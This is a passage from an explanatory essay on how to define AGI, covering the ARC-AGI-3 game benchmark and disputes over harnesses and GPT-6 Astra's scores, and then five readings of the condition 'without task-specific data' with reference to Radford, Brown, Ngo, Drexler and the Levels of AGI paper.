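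The foundation came to doubt that scores on its first two tests measured what it wanted. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and then train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Millions of repetitions would cover the possible puzzles so densely that few private puzzles would be far from one the model had practised, even if none had leaked. The developer would be using data to produce skill at a whole family of puzzles instead of a single one.

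The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours, but the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. It is much weaker evidence that this training raised the model's score, because knowing the colour code isn't enough to solve a puzzle, and nobody has shown how many of the model's correct answers depended on that training.

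### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet suggested improving his own test by letting test-takers try things out and get feedback, and by making the score depend on how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts this into practice with small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets a few keys and sometimes a cursor, but no rules or stated goal. To win, it has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan its moves.

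To make practice less useful, the foundation published only 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and use different mechanics. The foundation tests commercial models on half of them and reserves the other half for its competition.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline:

Level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

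A player that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and credit for beating the baseline is capped. Actions are a rough stand-in for experience in Chollet's formula, since each one gives the player a new observation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking does not lower the score, so a player may reason as long as it likes before it moves.

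At release the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, while the foundation said that humans "can solve 100% of the environments". This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it; the foundation rejected games that fewer people could finish. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. By that estimate, the gap between people and models in March 2026 was still very large, but about half as wide as the 100% figure suggested.

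### Is a harness a form of preparation?

To play a game, a model needs software, called a harness, that shows it the grid and passes on its moves. The foundation wanted the harness to be as plain as possible, on the grounds that an AGI would not need people to build it special software for each new task.

The foundation had evidence that special harnesses can produce misleading scores. A team at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. On a version of one other game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game it scored 0% both ways. The foundation also released a harness that cannot learn but gets 100% on every public game by replaying a human player's moves.

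OpenAI objected that the plain harness distorted the results. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history instead of losing the start. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

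GPT-6 Astra made the dispute more prominent in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The best score rose to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. The Standard run cost about $26,000 and the Provider Adapter run about $19,000.

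Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this mistake, which the site had also made. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. But the headline overstates the harness's role. Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, on games that the foundation considers easier, so the harness can't be the main source of the difference between the two models.

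A harness counts as task-specific preparation if it contains strategies or tools that people chose after studying the games. It then gives the model priors about the task, and under Chollet's definition these should count against it. The Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games. OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products, and they would help just as much with a long programming job. Human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Under the Standard harness, a model cannot do this unless it writes the thought down.

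The foundation replies, fairly, that models from different companies can only be compared through a common interface, and that an AGI should cope with having to choose its own notes. These are good reasons to report the lower number when ranking models, but weaker reasons to treat it as the true measure of how well Astra learns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both harnesses.

Training is a more serious worry than the harness. By September the public games had been available for about six months, and OpenAI had closely studied how its models failed at them. The private games may have been new to both Astra and its developers, but the developers already knew this kind of game. They could have trained Astra on thousands of similar games. The foundation's rules treat this as overfitting, but the foundation has no way to detect it from outside. Nothing the foundation has published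 about Astra shows that this happened. Still, the score is stronger evidence that Astra can learn a new game of a familiar kind than that it can learn an unfamiliar kind of task.

### What a perfect score leaves out

With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation, which measures efficient learning by the number of actions taken, had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even once machines could finish the games. Astra saved actions partly by inventing a compact notation for each game to record where things were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

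ARC Prize nevertheless says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not changed its standard after the fact. Its reason is that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules, a definite end, and actions that always have the same effect in the same situation. By contrast, when people run a school or investigate a disease, the goal is often in dispute and the feedback may take years.

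The foundation describes its tests as measuring the gap that remains between AI and human-level AGI, and it replaces each test once models master it. A system that fails such a test is not an AGI in the foundation's sense, but passing shows only that the test is no longer useful. This is logically sound but awkward for anyone who wants to know when AGI has arrived, since no score can establish that it has. The natural end point for the tests would be when nobody can devise a task that ordinary people learn easily and the best systems don't, and people may search for a long time before they agree that they can't find one.

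A related objection is that all three tests use one class of puzzle, with coloured cells on a grid. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had not established whether ARC scores predict anything else. He hoped that a system able to solve ARC could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations, but he recalled that Allen Newell had once expected progress in chess to reveal how human thought works. Deep Blue beat the world champion, and its designers learned mostly about chess. The o3 result and later ones came from broadly useful models, so success on ARC is less likely to be as narrow as success at chess was, but this doesn't show that a model's ARC score indicates how quickly it would learn bookkeeping at an unfamiliar firm.

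Even within the games, people disagree about what the score measures. A person sees a picture, while a model in these tests receives a long grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception rather than planning determines the results. The foundation had ruled this out because Opus 4.6 did so well on one game with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model write programs to process what it had seen, and those programs may have handled some of the perception. If poor perception limited the scores, the early results near zero understated how well models could learn, and scores may have risen later partly because models got better at reading grids.

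The tests also control for only some of the variables in Chollet's formula. They count actions, which correspond to experience, but they don't measure priors. They only use games for which Core Knowledge should be enough. Chollet wrote that such a test should not be used for systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and a model that has absorbed a large part of the internet surely has them. Much of that knowledge is irrelevant to a grid game, so the formula would hardly penalise the model for it. Some of it, such as descriptions and source code of thousands of video games, is probably relevant. Human testers may have played video games too, but far fewer.

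Cost is another measure of efficiency. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### The five cases

The entries in the table are estimates because nobody can calculate Chollet's formula and none of the three definitions has an agreed pass mark.

| Case | Chollet: efficient learning | Wang: adapting with too little | Superhuman adaptable intelligence |
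|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Low | Barely, and only within board games | Fails for lack of range |
| GPT-3 | Very low, with 0% on ARC-AGI-1 | Slightly, within a prompt | Fails |
| Bundle of specialists | Close to zero on a new task | Fails | Fails without its developers |
| Ordinary adult | High, and the standard for others | Passes | Fails |
| GPT-6 Astra | High on small games, unknown elsewhere | Adapts, with a great deal of computing power | Not shown |

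Chollet's definition applies to AlphaZero's learning method rather than to the networks it trains. He calls a network that plays chess a skill program, the product of learning, and only the method that produced it can be intelligent. By this definition the method does badly, because it needs so many games and works only where it knows the rules. It would do better if judged by how long it takes to learn, the measure that Goldfeder and colleagues prefer, and it ends up playing better than people. But it can't adapt to tasks such as translation.

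The bundle of specialists meets most of the earlier definitions but does not meet this one, because it depends on its developers for every new task, however many specialists it has. If one counts the developers as part of the system, the combination learns quite well, but then most of its intelligence comes from the developers.

The ordinary adult does better here than under any earlier definition, because skills she could learn now count. She fails only the superhuman standard, since she can't learn to exceed the best humans at everything. Ordinary adults score 48% on average on ARC-AGI-3, so the baseline is demanding even on a test designed to be easy for people.

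Astra is again hard to classify. Aguilera Briones found that definitions based on acquiring skills did not support the claim that AGI had arrived, but he used evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in the ARC competition solved 24% of the puzzles. Since Astra's results, that low score is no longer a reason to reject the claim. To meet the foundation's definition, Astra would have to learn any skill that a person can, and so far it has been directly compared with people only on a few dozen small games.

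## What "without task-specific data" can mean

Chollet's definition allows a system some preparation and lowers its score accordingly. The condition "without task-specific data" is stricter, because it requires a system to perform an unfamiliar task with no such data. Whether a system meets the condition depends on what counts as data for a task, when the system receives the data, and where one task ends and the next begins. These questions hardly arose in the research that the phrase comes from, because each task there had its own dataset.

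### A dataset for every task

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues called systems that were each trained on one task's dataset "narrow experts". They wanted systems that could do many tasks "without the need to manually create and label a training dataset for each one".

Other researchers had trained one model on several datasets, but the two most ambitious attempts used only 10 and 17 datasets. A model needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise within a task, and Radford and colleagues suspected that it might need about as many datasets to generalise across tasks. They thought it would be very hard to make that many.

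OpenAI's researchers looked for examples of tasks in ordinary text. One web page, for instance, quotes a man who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum", which gives a model an example of translation to learn from. The researchers trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. They did not select pages to suit particular tasks, because they did not want to assume which tasks the model would face.

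GPT-2 could then attempt tasks without further training. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after an article. The summaries scored barely better than three random sentences from the article. But removing the shorthand lowered the score from 21.4 to 15.0, so it did work as an instruction. GPT-2 was better at answering questions about a passage. It scored 55 on a test where people score 89 and matched or beat three of four comparison systems. Those systems had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers that GPT-2 did not use.

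*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, treats reliance on task-specific data as a matter of degree. It describes four ways to use a model. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, few-shot use roughly 10 to 100, one-shot use one, and zero-shot use none. The paper notes that researchers had sometimes used "zero-shot" to mean only that the weights stayed fixed. Radford and colleagues had used the term this way, since the prompts for their translation test included pairs of English and French sentences.

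GPT-3, a pretrained model, sometimes needed very few examples to do a task well. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, it needed fewer than eight examples per test to get a higher overall score than BERT-Large, an earlier model that researchers had fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. But GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and rewording the prompt did not help.

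Brown and colleagues had three reasons for avoiding a separate dataset for each task. Such datasets are often difficult to collect, a model trained on a narrow one may learn accidental patterns in it, and people don't need one to learn a task. The third reason is close to what writers on AGI have in mind, but Brown and colleagues did not conclude that a model should have to do without any examples. Even a person asked for "a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what to include. Brown and colleagues thought that giving a model one example was often the fairest comparison with people, so a condition that forbids all examples may be stricter than the one people meet.

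### Reprogramming, retraining and data

Similar wording also appears in general definitions. Under popular definitions, an AGI can solve new problems without task-specific reprogramming, and an overview of AGI by the engineers' association IEEE describes a capacity to transfer knowledge to a new setting "without task-specific retraining". The idea did not come only from language models, since Adams and colleagues had ruled out reprogramming in 2012 with Watson in mind.

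These phrases rule out different things. Reprogramming means people rewrite the software, retraining means the weights change, and data means examples or practice. AlphaZero learns chess and Go with the same program, so it needs little reprogramming beyond the rules of each game, but it needs retraining for each one. GPT-3 can use a hundred examples in a prompt without retraining, but those examples are still data for the task. An accountant's software may need neither data nor retraining when a tax rate changes, because a programmer types in the new rate.

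A definition that rules out only reprogramming is easy to meet, because a developer can train the same software on a new dataset instead. Adding the word "data" to the condition excludes such retraining, but the word can be read in several ways.

### Five readings

The readings below run roughly from weak to strong. All of them allow the system to be told what the task is and given the material to work on. A translator, for example, needs the text to be translated, and having that text doesn't count as preparation.

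On the weakest reading, nobody may build a fine-tuning dataset for the task, a practice that Radford and colleagues hoped to end. The system can still have instructions, a few examples and a manual, and it can improve with practice on the job. Its pretraining text may also contain many examples of the task, as long as nobody put them there for that purpose.

A stricter-sounding reading, **fixed weights**, allows no change to the weights once the system is given the task. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way. The prompt can include instructions, a manual and examples, as long as they fit. The system can also practice if it keeps what it learns as text, although such notes may not amount to lasting skill.

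This reading is a poor guide to how much data a system needed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution to a single puzzle in response to feedback. Some adjust the weights of a very small network with no pretraining. A system that adjusts its weights using a puzzle's three examples breaks the rule, while GPT-3 with a hundred examples in its prompt satisfies it. A developer could also satisfy it by training a model on a million exam questions the month before the exam. The rule also makes little sense for people, because learning changes the brain.

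**No examples in training.** On this reading, the task must not appear anywhere in the system's training data, even by accident. The system may still have trained on related tasks, and it may receive instructions, examples, a manual and practice on the job when it is given the task. GPT-2's translation fails this test. Radford and colleagues had removed non-English pages from its training data, but about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 learned enough from this, and from English pages that quoted French, to translate French badly but far better than chance.

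The best early evidence that a model could meet this reading came from artificial tasks. In one, Brown and colleagues put a random symbol or space between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 for the original. It succeeded 8% of the time from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. They took this as a sign that it was learning the task from the prompt, though they could not rule out something similar in the pretraining text.

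"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also considers the possibility that the examples helped GPT-3 recognise which of its existing skills to use, without teaching it a new one. The paper suggests that the balance between learning and recognising probably varies from task to task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pretraining, for instance, but it may have learned to unscramble words from the examples. The paper adds that it is unclear even for people which skills they learn from scratch and which they put together from earlier experience.

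**No anticipation.** This reading requires that a system's developers did not foresee the task, much as Chollet's developer-aware generalisation does. This rules out preparing the system by training it on similar tasks or building in useful assumptions, which developers could otherwise do without giving it any examples of the task. When given the task, the system may still have instructions, examples, a manual and practice. It may even have come across the task in training, if the developers didn't know.

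This reading is hard to meet because the developers of a general assistant try to foresee every task. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company uses other models to generate data for tasks and formats "where specialized training data is comparatively scarce". OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real office work. Filling each gap in the training data makes Astra more useful, but it leaves one fewer task on which Astra could meet this reading.

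Under the last reading, **no special equipment**, the system may not use any tool, prompt or harness built for the task. It may use a calculator, a notepad or a web browser if it has them for every task. It may also have ordinary instructions, a manual written for human staff, practice on the job itself, and examples that come with the job, such as last year's completed form.

Kriuk (2026) gives a reason to care about equipment in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, arguing that choosing a prompt or the documents a model should look up brings back the human decisions that large models were supposed to make unnecessary. In his words, "The human has been moved, not removed." GPT-3's tests partly support his argument. The researchers wrote prompts for particular tests and, where they could, used practice questions to choose how many examples to include in the final run.

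If choosing the words of a request counted as task-specific help, people would fail the condition too, since a manager also has to decide what to tell a new employee and which files to hand over. A fairer test is whether a competent person would need the same help. This test allows written instructions but excludes a prompt that somebody reworded twenty times until the model's score went up.

The order from weak to strong is only approximate, because a system can meet a strict reading and fail a looser one. The model that trained on a million exam questions has fixed weights during the exam, but it has already had task-specific data. GPT-2's developers tried to remove French from its training text, so they had not planned to teach it French, but some French remained and the model trained on it. The strictest form of the condition therefore requires all five readings at once.

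### A bar examination and a new card game

The readings differ most clearly when a current language model has to pass a bar examination or use written rules to play a card game invented that morning.

| Reading | Passing a bar examination | Playing the new card game |
|---|---|---|
| No dataset | Met only if the developers did not train the model on exam questions for this purpose | Met, unless someone generates practice games this afternoon and trains the model on them |
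| Fixed weights | Met, whatever the developers did earlier | Met if the model plays from the rules in its prompt |
| No examples in training | Almost certainly not met, since past questions and answers are on the web | Met for this game, but not for card games in general |
| No anticipation | Not met, since the exam is an obvious test for a language model | Met for this game, though developers expect users to bring new games |
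| No special equipment | Met if the model gets only the exam paper | Met if the model gets only the rules and a report of each move |

Even on the weakest reading, it is hard to tell whether Astra meets the condition for the bar exam. OpenAI lists legal and government resources and document-sharing services among the main types of site it crawled. The summary does not mention bar exams, but its descriptions are too broad to rule them out. Practice questions could be in the crawled pages, the material from professionals, the synthetic data, or all three.

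Human candidates don't meet the condition for this exam either, since most of them study law for years and then work through commercial practice papers for the exam. Passing the exam shows that a model can recall a lot of law and apply it to exam questions, which matters under a definition based on human performance or paid work. It doesn't show that the model can handle an unfamiliar task, because the exam is already familiar to it.

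The card game is a much better test of the condition, because nobody could have collected examples of it beforehand. An adult can read a page of rules, ask a question or two, play a clumsy first hand and soon play sensibly. The nearest published evidence for Astra is its result on the small video games of ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize attributes partly to its turning unfamiliar surroundings into logical rules. Those games are harder than the card game in one respect, because the player has to discover the rules. But card games usually involve chance, hidden cards and an opponent who may bluff, whereas the ARC games involve no chance. Good results on the ARC games make it likely that Astra would play the new card game legally, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would play.

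### The five cases

The table gives each case a task that illustrates something about the readings. A single task would not suit all five cases, since AlphaZero cannot read a page of rules and the bundle has no specialist for a game invented today.

| Case and task | No dataset | Fixed weights | No examples in training | No anticipation | No special equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, a new board game | Fails if self-play counts | Fails | Fails | Passes in part | Fails |
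| GPT-3, removing symbols from words | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Probably passes | Doubtful |
| Bundle of specialists, a task it covers | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ordinary adult, the new card game | Passes | Does not apply | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| GPT-6 Astra, drafting a contract | Unknown | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

AlphaZero needs no human games, but it depends more heavily on task-specific data than GPT-3 does, because the games it plays against itself count as task-specific data. Those games are practice for one task beforehand, which differs from improving while doing the task. DeepMind did not have to foresee the particular game, but it did design the method for board games, and a programmer has to write the game's rules in a form the program can use.

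The task on which GPT-3 comes closest to meeting the condition has little value. Even on that task, it needed a hundred examples to reach 67% accuracy, while a person would understand what to do after one or two. If help that a competent person would not need counts as special equipment, then most of those examples count. GPT-3's more useful skills, such as translation, do not meet the condition if it forbids examples of the task in the training data.

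The bundle meets the condition only under the reading that requires the weights to stay fixed, because its developers did all the training beforehand. A definition of AGI could not rely on that reading to exclude it. The bundle fails the equipment reading almost by definition, because each specialist is a tool built for one task.

The adult meets the condition for the card game, though parents and teachers have been preparing her for such games since childhood by teaching her to read, take turns and keep a hand of cards hidden. If the task were drafting a contract, she would fail the condition under every reading that applies to people, because she would first have to learn how.

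Astra can do at least some of what she can't, probably partly because it was prepared for that kind of work. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "targeted training for professional environments" for some of its skill with documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Contracts are common on the web, so Astra was surely trained on many. It is not public whether anyone also built a dataset of contracts for it. Astra is more capable than the adult on this task, but neither shows the ability that the condition describes.

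### How many tasks are there?

All of these judgments depend on what counts as one task. When each task had its own dataset, researchers could count tasks by counting datasets. Radford and colleagues did roughly this when they treated each pairing of a dataset with a training goal as a single item. General text isn't divided into tasks this way, so anyone who applies the condition to a model trained on it has to decide what counts as one task.

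Whether a model has task-specific data depends on how broadly a task is defined. If mathematics is one task, any model trained on a mathematics textbook has seen examples of it, so no proof it produces would count as success at an unfamiliar task. If each problem is a separate task, almost every task is new, and even a pocket calculator succeeds at unfamiliar tasks.

Whether GPT-3 did arithmetic without task-specific data depends on what counts as a task. Brown and colleagues gave it 2,000 three-digit additions, such as 348 + 276, and searched its training data for them in two common formats. They found 17. If each sum is a separate task, the search found no data for more than 99% of the tasks, but if addition is a single task, the training data included examples of it. GPT-3 got 80% of the sums right, and some of its mistakes came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating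 rather than recalling answers. Depending on the definition of a task, it either succeeded at about 1,600 unfamiliar tasks or showed moderate skill at one familiar task.

If tasks are counted by how far a skill transfers, no system can meet the condition. By this measure, adding numbers of different lengths is one task for a child who has learned to carry, because she can add longer numbers by repeating the same step. It looked more like several tasks for GPT-3, which got every two-digit addition in the test right, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. The problem is that a task would then be new only when existing skills don't transfer to it, so any system that succeeded at a task would show that the task was not new.

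The units therefore have to come from outside the system under test. They could be based on how people learn, so that two pieces of work would belong to the same task if a person who can do one can do the other without more training. By this rule, three-digit and five-digit sums are one task, while drafting contracts and reading medical scans are separate tasks. The rule suits definitions that compare machines with people. It is less reliable for judging what is new to a machine, because a change that no person would notice, such as a different way of writing out a grid, can greatly affect a model's performance.

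Even a sensible rule leaves borderline cases. Suppose AlphaZero plays a human whose habits and favourite openings never came up in its games against itself. One could say that AlphaZero is doing the task it trained for against a different opponent, in which case it does not meet the condition. One could also say that playing people is a second task, which AlphaZero manages with no data from human games. It then meets the condition, at least on the readings about data. The program is the same under both descriptions, and it generalizes only slightly under either, since the board, the rules and the goal are unchanged.

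When people call a task unfamiliar, they usually care about that distance, which comes in degrees. The new card game may be whist with one rule changed, or it may have no tricks, suits or turns. Both games are new, but success at the first shows little more than careful reading. A claim that a system met the condition is easier to judge if it specifies whether the system had encountered no earlier game with these rules, no earlier card game, or no earlier game of any kind. For a model trained on much of the web, only the first is likely to be true.

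## Whether the condition belongs in the definition

A definition of AGI could set a standard of performance and ignore how the system was trained to meet it, as the economic definitions do. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that training matters because some of the most valuable work offers too little data for developers to train a system on it directly, so a machine that does this work must be able to do it without such data.

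### Ngo's two approaches

Ngo contrasts two ways of building a system that does well at many tasks. In a task-based approach, developers optimise it for each task separately. In a generalisation-based approach, the system can work out new tasks with little or no training on them, because it reuses what it learned elsewhere.

He compares the task-based approach to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere, but only after someone has designed a way to use it for each purpose. The programs that learned Go, StarCraft and Dota 2 are examples of this approach, because each could play only the game it had practised at length. His examples of generalisation are GPT-2 and GPT-3.

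Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because people can divide work into tasks in different ways, as with AlphaZero's games against humans. He also allows a little training on the new task, whereas the condition allows none.

### Why some work needs generalisation

Ngo first argues that much important work is open-ended. His main example is running a company. A chief executive sets the company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. The right choices depend on the industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors, the government, and how all of these will change over decades.

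He then argues that such work offers too little data to train on. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but nobody can simulate a company and the economy around it in enough detail to practise on. There are also too few real chief executives to learn from. If each makes one major decision a week for 20 years, that is about 1,000 decisions, so a billion decisions would take a million careers. Programs that learn by trial and error often need billions of steps for much simpler tasks.

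People do this work anyway, which Ngo attributes to the skills they bring to it. Evolution equipped humans to learn quickly, control their bodies and deal with each other, and childhood adds language and much knowledge about society. Almost none of this learning happens on the job. Ngo thinks abstraction is especially useful, because someone who notices what several situations have in common can understand the next one without starting from scratch.

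Ngo concludes that a machine will have to do such work in a similar way. Developers could train it on tasks with plenty of data, such as following instructions in a simulated world, and rely on the planning and learning skills it gains there to carry over. He uses "AGI" for systems that generalise well enough to match humans on a wide range of tasks, including those with little data.

In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a later interview with Daniel Filan, Ngo connects success without task-specific data to two other signs of generality: coping with many environments and acting coherently for weeks or months. In a narrow domain, a system can memorise rules of thumb or store everything it needs in its weights, but this works much less well when environments vary, data are scarce or a task lasts for months. Such success is therefore good evidence of generalisation, because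 memorisation is unlikely to explain it.

The step about people is weaker than the others. Most chief executives have practiced parts of the job by managing smaller teams and budgets for many years. Ngo's point holds if it is about the quantity of data, since even a long career provides very little by machine learning standards.

A more serious limitation is that the argument mainly predicts which approach will succeed. Ngo expected the task-based approach to go far where data are plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the other approach did, and thought it might automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He allowed that an enormous effort to train an AI directly on a chief executive's job might succeed, though he expected generalisation to produce an artificial chief executive first.

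If he is right, a definition hardly needs the condition, because it could include running a company in its list of tasks and only systems that generalise would pass. The condition matters if he is wrong and somebody gets a system to pass every task by preparing it for each one. People who would refuse to call that system an AGI need the condition, or something like it, to explain why.

### Many services and a way to make more

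In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a different route to generality, which he calls comprehensive AI services. Specialised systems would perform bounded tasks for clients, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft, and one of these services would be developing new ones. His main motive is safety, because he thinks people can test and control stable products more easily than a single agent that keeps modifying itself. But he also means the collection of services to be fully general, and says that "comprehensive" is in effect equivalent to "general" in AGI.

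He pictures all possible tasks laid out in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space, and a request goes to a service that covers it. If no service covers a request, a system that specialises in training other systems fills the gap, perhaps by adapting a neighbouring service. If that doesn't work, a broader and slower research system looks for new network designs, training methods and data. The first request in a gap is therefore expensive, because somebody has to pay for the data and computing power that the new service needs.

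Drexler argues for specialists by pointing to companies, which employ organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and sales staff. They can train separately because knowledge of one field is of little use in the others. A single system that did all their work would have to reproduce the same divisions internally. He cites a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017 with thousands of small, identical networks. During training, each network came to specialise in peculiar features of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned it a role.

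He also distinguishes learning from competence. People consider a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because he does his job well. The two are hard to separate in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system with one process and then releasing a fixed version that does the work. A collection of services can therefore learn even if it includes a service that never does, as long as the development system can learn for that service.

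Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar case for specialists and answer an obvious objection, Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a field. They accept Sutton's observation but argue that it is no reason to stop specialising. Developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein shapes, but the system may still do better if it works only on proteins.

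Ngo's argument can be used to reply to Drexler. A development system could easily make a service that reads a new kind of invoice, because companies have plenty of invoices. It would have far less data for making a service that runs a company. It would have to work out what good leadership requires by generalising from what it knew about other things. The collection still needs the ability that Ngo describes, but in the development system rather than in each service.

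Drexler doesn't have to disagree, since he equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He objects to the assumption that this ability must belong to a single agent. Ngo gives an engineering reason to expect one system instead of many. He told Filan that developers get good results by training a whole system on the same feedback, because all its parts then adjust to work together. A single system may therefore be more efficient, but this doesn't show that a collection of systems couldn't be general.

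This affects which readings of the condition can go into a definition. If a collection could fill any gap within minutes and without human help, it would be strange to deny that it was general. Yet it would do this by gathering a dataset and training new weights for each new service. That would break the rule that weights stay fixed, and also the rule against building a dataset for the task, unless that rule applies only to people. A definition could still forbid examples in training and anticipation by developers, because those readings concern preparation before the task arrives and allow practice afterwards. It could also ban special equipment if the ban applied only to equipment that people build for the system. The system could then make its own, as a carpenter makes a guide for an awkward cut.

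For the same reason, it matters a lot who develops each new service. If human engineers have to spend six months on each one, the collection is just the bundle of specialists.

### What a system can do and how it came to do it

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Levels of AGI grid, sets out six principles for a definition. One is to focus on "capabilities, not processes". The condition appears to break this principle, because it concerns how a system became good at a task.

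Morris and colleagues have practical reasons for the principle. A machine's capabilities are easier to measure than whether it thinks, and they matter more for judging its effects. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so a definition that required consciousness would be unusable. A definition that required brain-like processes could exclude systems for no good reason, since transformers, the networks behind today's language models, perform well even though they don't learn the way humans do.

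A thought experiment supports leaving the condition out of the definition. Suppose two models have identical weights, but one got them by training on a million contracts and the other got them by chance. The two would respond in the same way to any request. Under a condition about training history, one could still qualify as an AGI and the other not, which would be odd.

The same paper nevertheless includes learning among the abilities that generality depends on. It approves of a definition by Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, under which an AGI is not specialised for particular tasks but can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. It also observes that people tend to associate AGI with abilities that developers did not explicitly anticipate, which is close to the condition's requirement that tasks be unanticipated. The principle is therefore compatible with an interest in unfamiliar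 tasks, and only requires a definition to describe an ability to do them.

A definition can require the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, and the facts about training then help a tester decide which tasks are unfamiliar. Similarly, a music examiner who tests sight-reading gives the candidate a piece she has never played, because practice would turn the exercise into a test of memory. The two identical models would be equally able to handle unfamiliar tasks, although a tester would have to avoid contracts when examining the first.

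Given this objection, the rule about fixed weights should be dropped, because it restricts the mechanism a system uses rather than what the system can achieve. The rules about datasets, examples and anticipation can still guide the choice of test tasks, but a system should not have to meet them on every task. The ban on special equipment is still useful, because a tester has to know whether an ability belongs to the system or to something that people added for the occasion.

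### Surgeons train for surgery

If general intelligence required handling every unfamiliar task without task-specific data, no human would have it. Nobody can learn to operate on a patient from a page of instructions, for example. Surgeons go to medical school and then operate under supervision for years, and this training, which other surgeons designed for them, is task-specific data by any reading.

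A definition could keep the strict wording but require the ability only for tasks that people manage without special training, such as playing a new card game, using an unfamiliar coffee machine or covering for a colleague who is ill. This would leave out skilled professional work, which is a large part of what people want from an AGI.

It is better to compare how much task-specific data a machine and a person need. Suppose a trainee surgeon takes part in five operations a week, 48 weeks a year, for six years, or 1,440 operations in total. A machine that reached her level after a similar number would have learned surgery much as a person does, but one that needed 10 million would not. The condition then limits a system to about as much task-specific data as a capable person would need for the same task. That is a page of rules and a few practice hands for the card game, and several years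 of training for surgery.

With this change, the condition is close to Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns. It also requires someone to decide what counts as a human's training data. Ngo describes evolution and childhood as a kind of training, and if they count, pretraining on a large part of the web seems less excessive. But evolution included no surgery, while the web includes surgical textbooks and descriptions of thousands of operations. The fairest comparison seems to be between the task-specific data that each learner receives. Surgical textbooks would then count whether a trainee reads them or they appear in a machine's pretraining data.

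Even so, a machine that learns slowly may be cheaper than people who learn fast. Drexler notes that people pass on knowledge through teaching and study, whereas a new copy of an AI system can download it. A hospital group that trained one machine on 10 million operations would pay for that training once, but every new human surgeon needs six years of training. Inefficient learning is therefore affordable for tasks that come up often, but it is a much greater handicap for tasks that come up once, because the system can't reuse what it learned.

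The objection shows that the bans on datasets, examples and anticipation cannot be absolute, since medical schools collect examples of operations and foresee that their students will need them. It does not rule out limits on the amount of preparation. The equipment rule needs a similar allowance, because surgeons use instruments made for surgery. It should let a machine have whatever equipment a competent person would need for the job.

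### If training covers nearly everything

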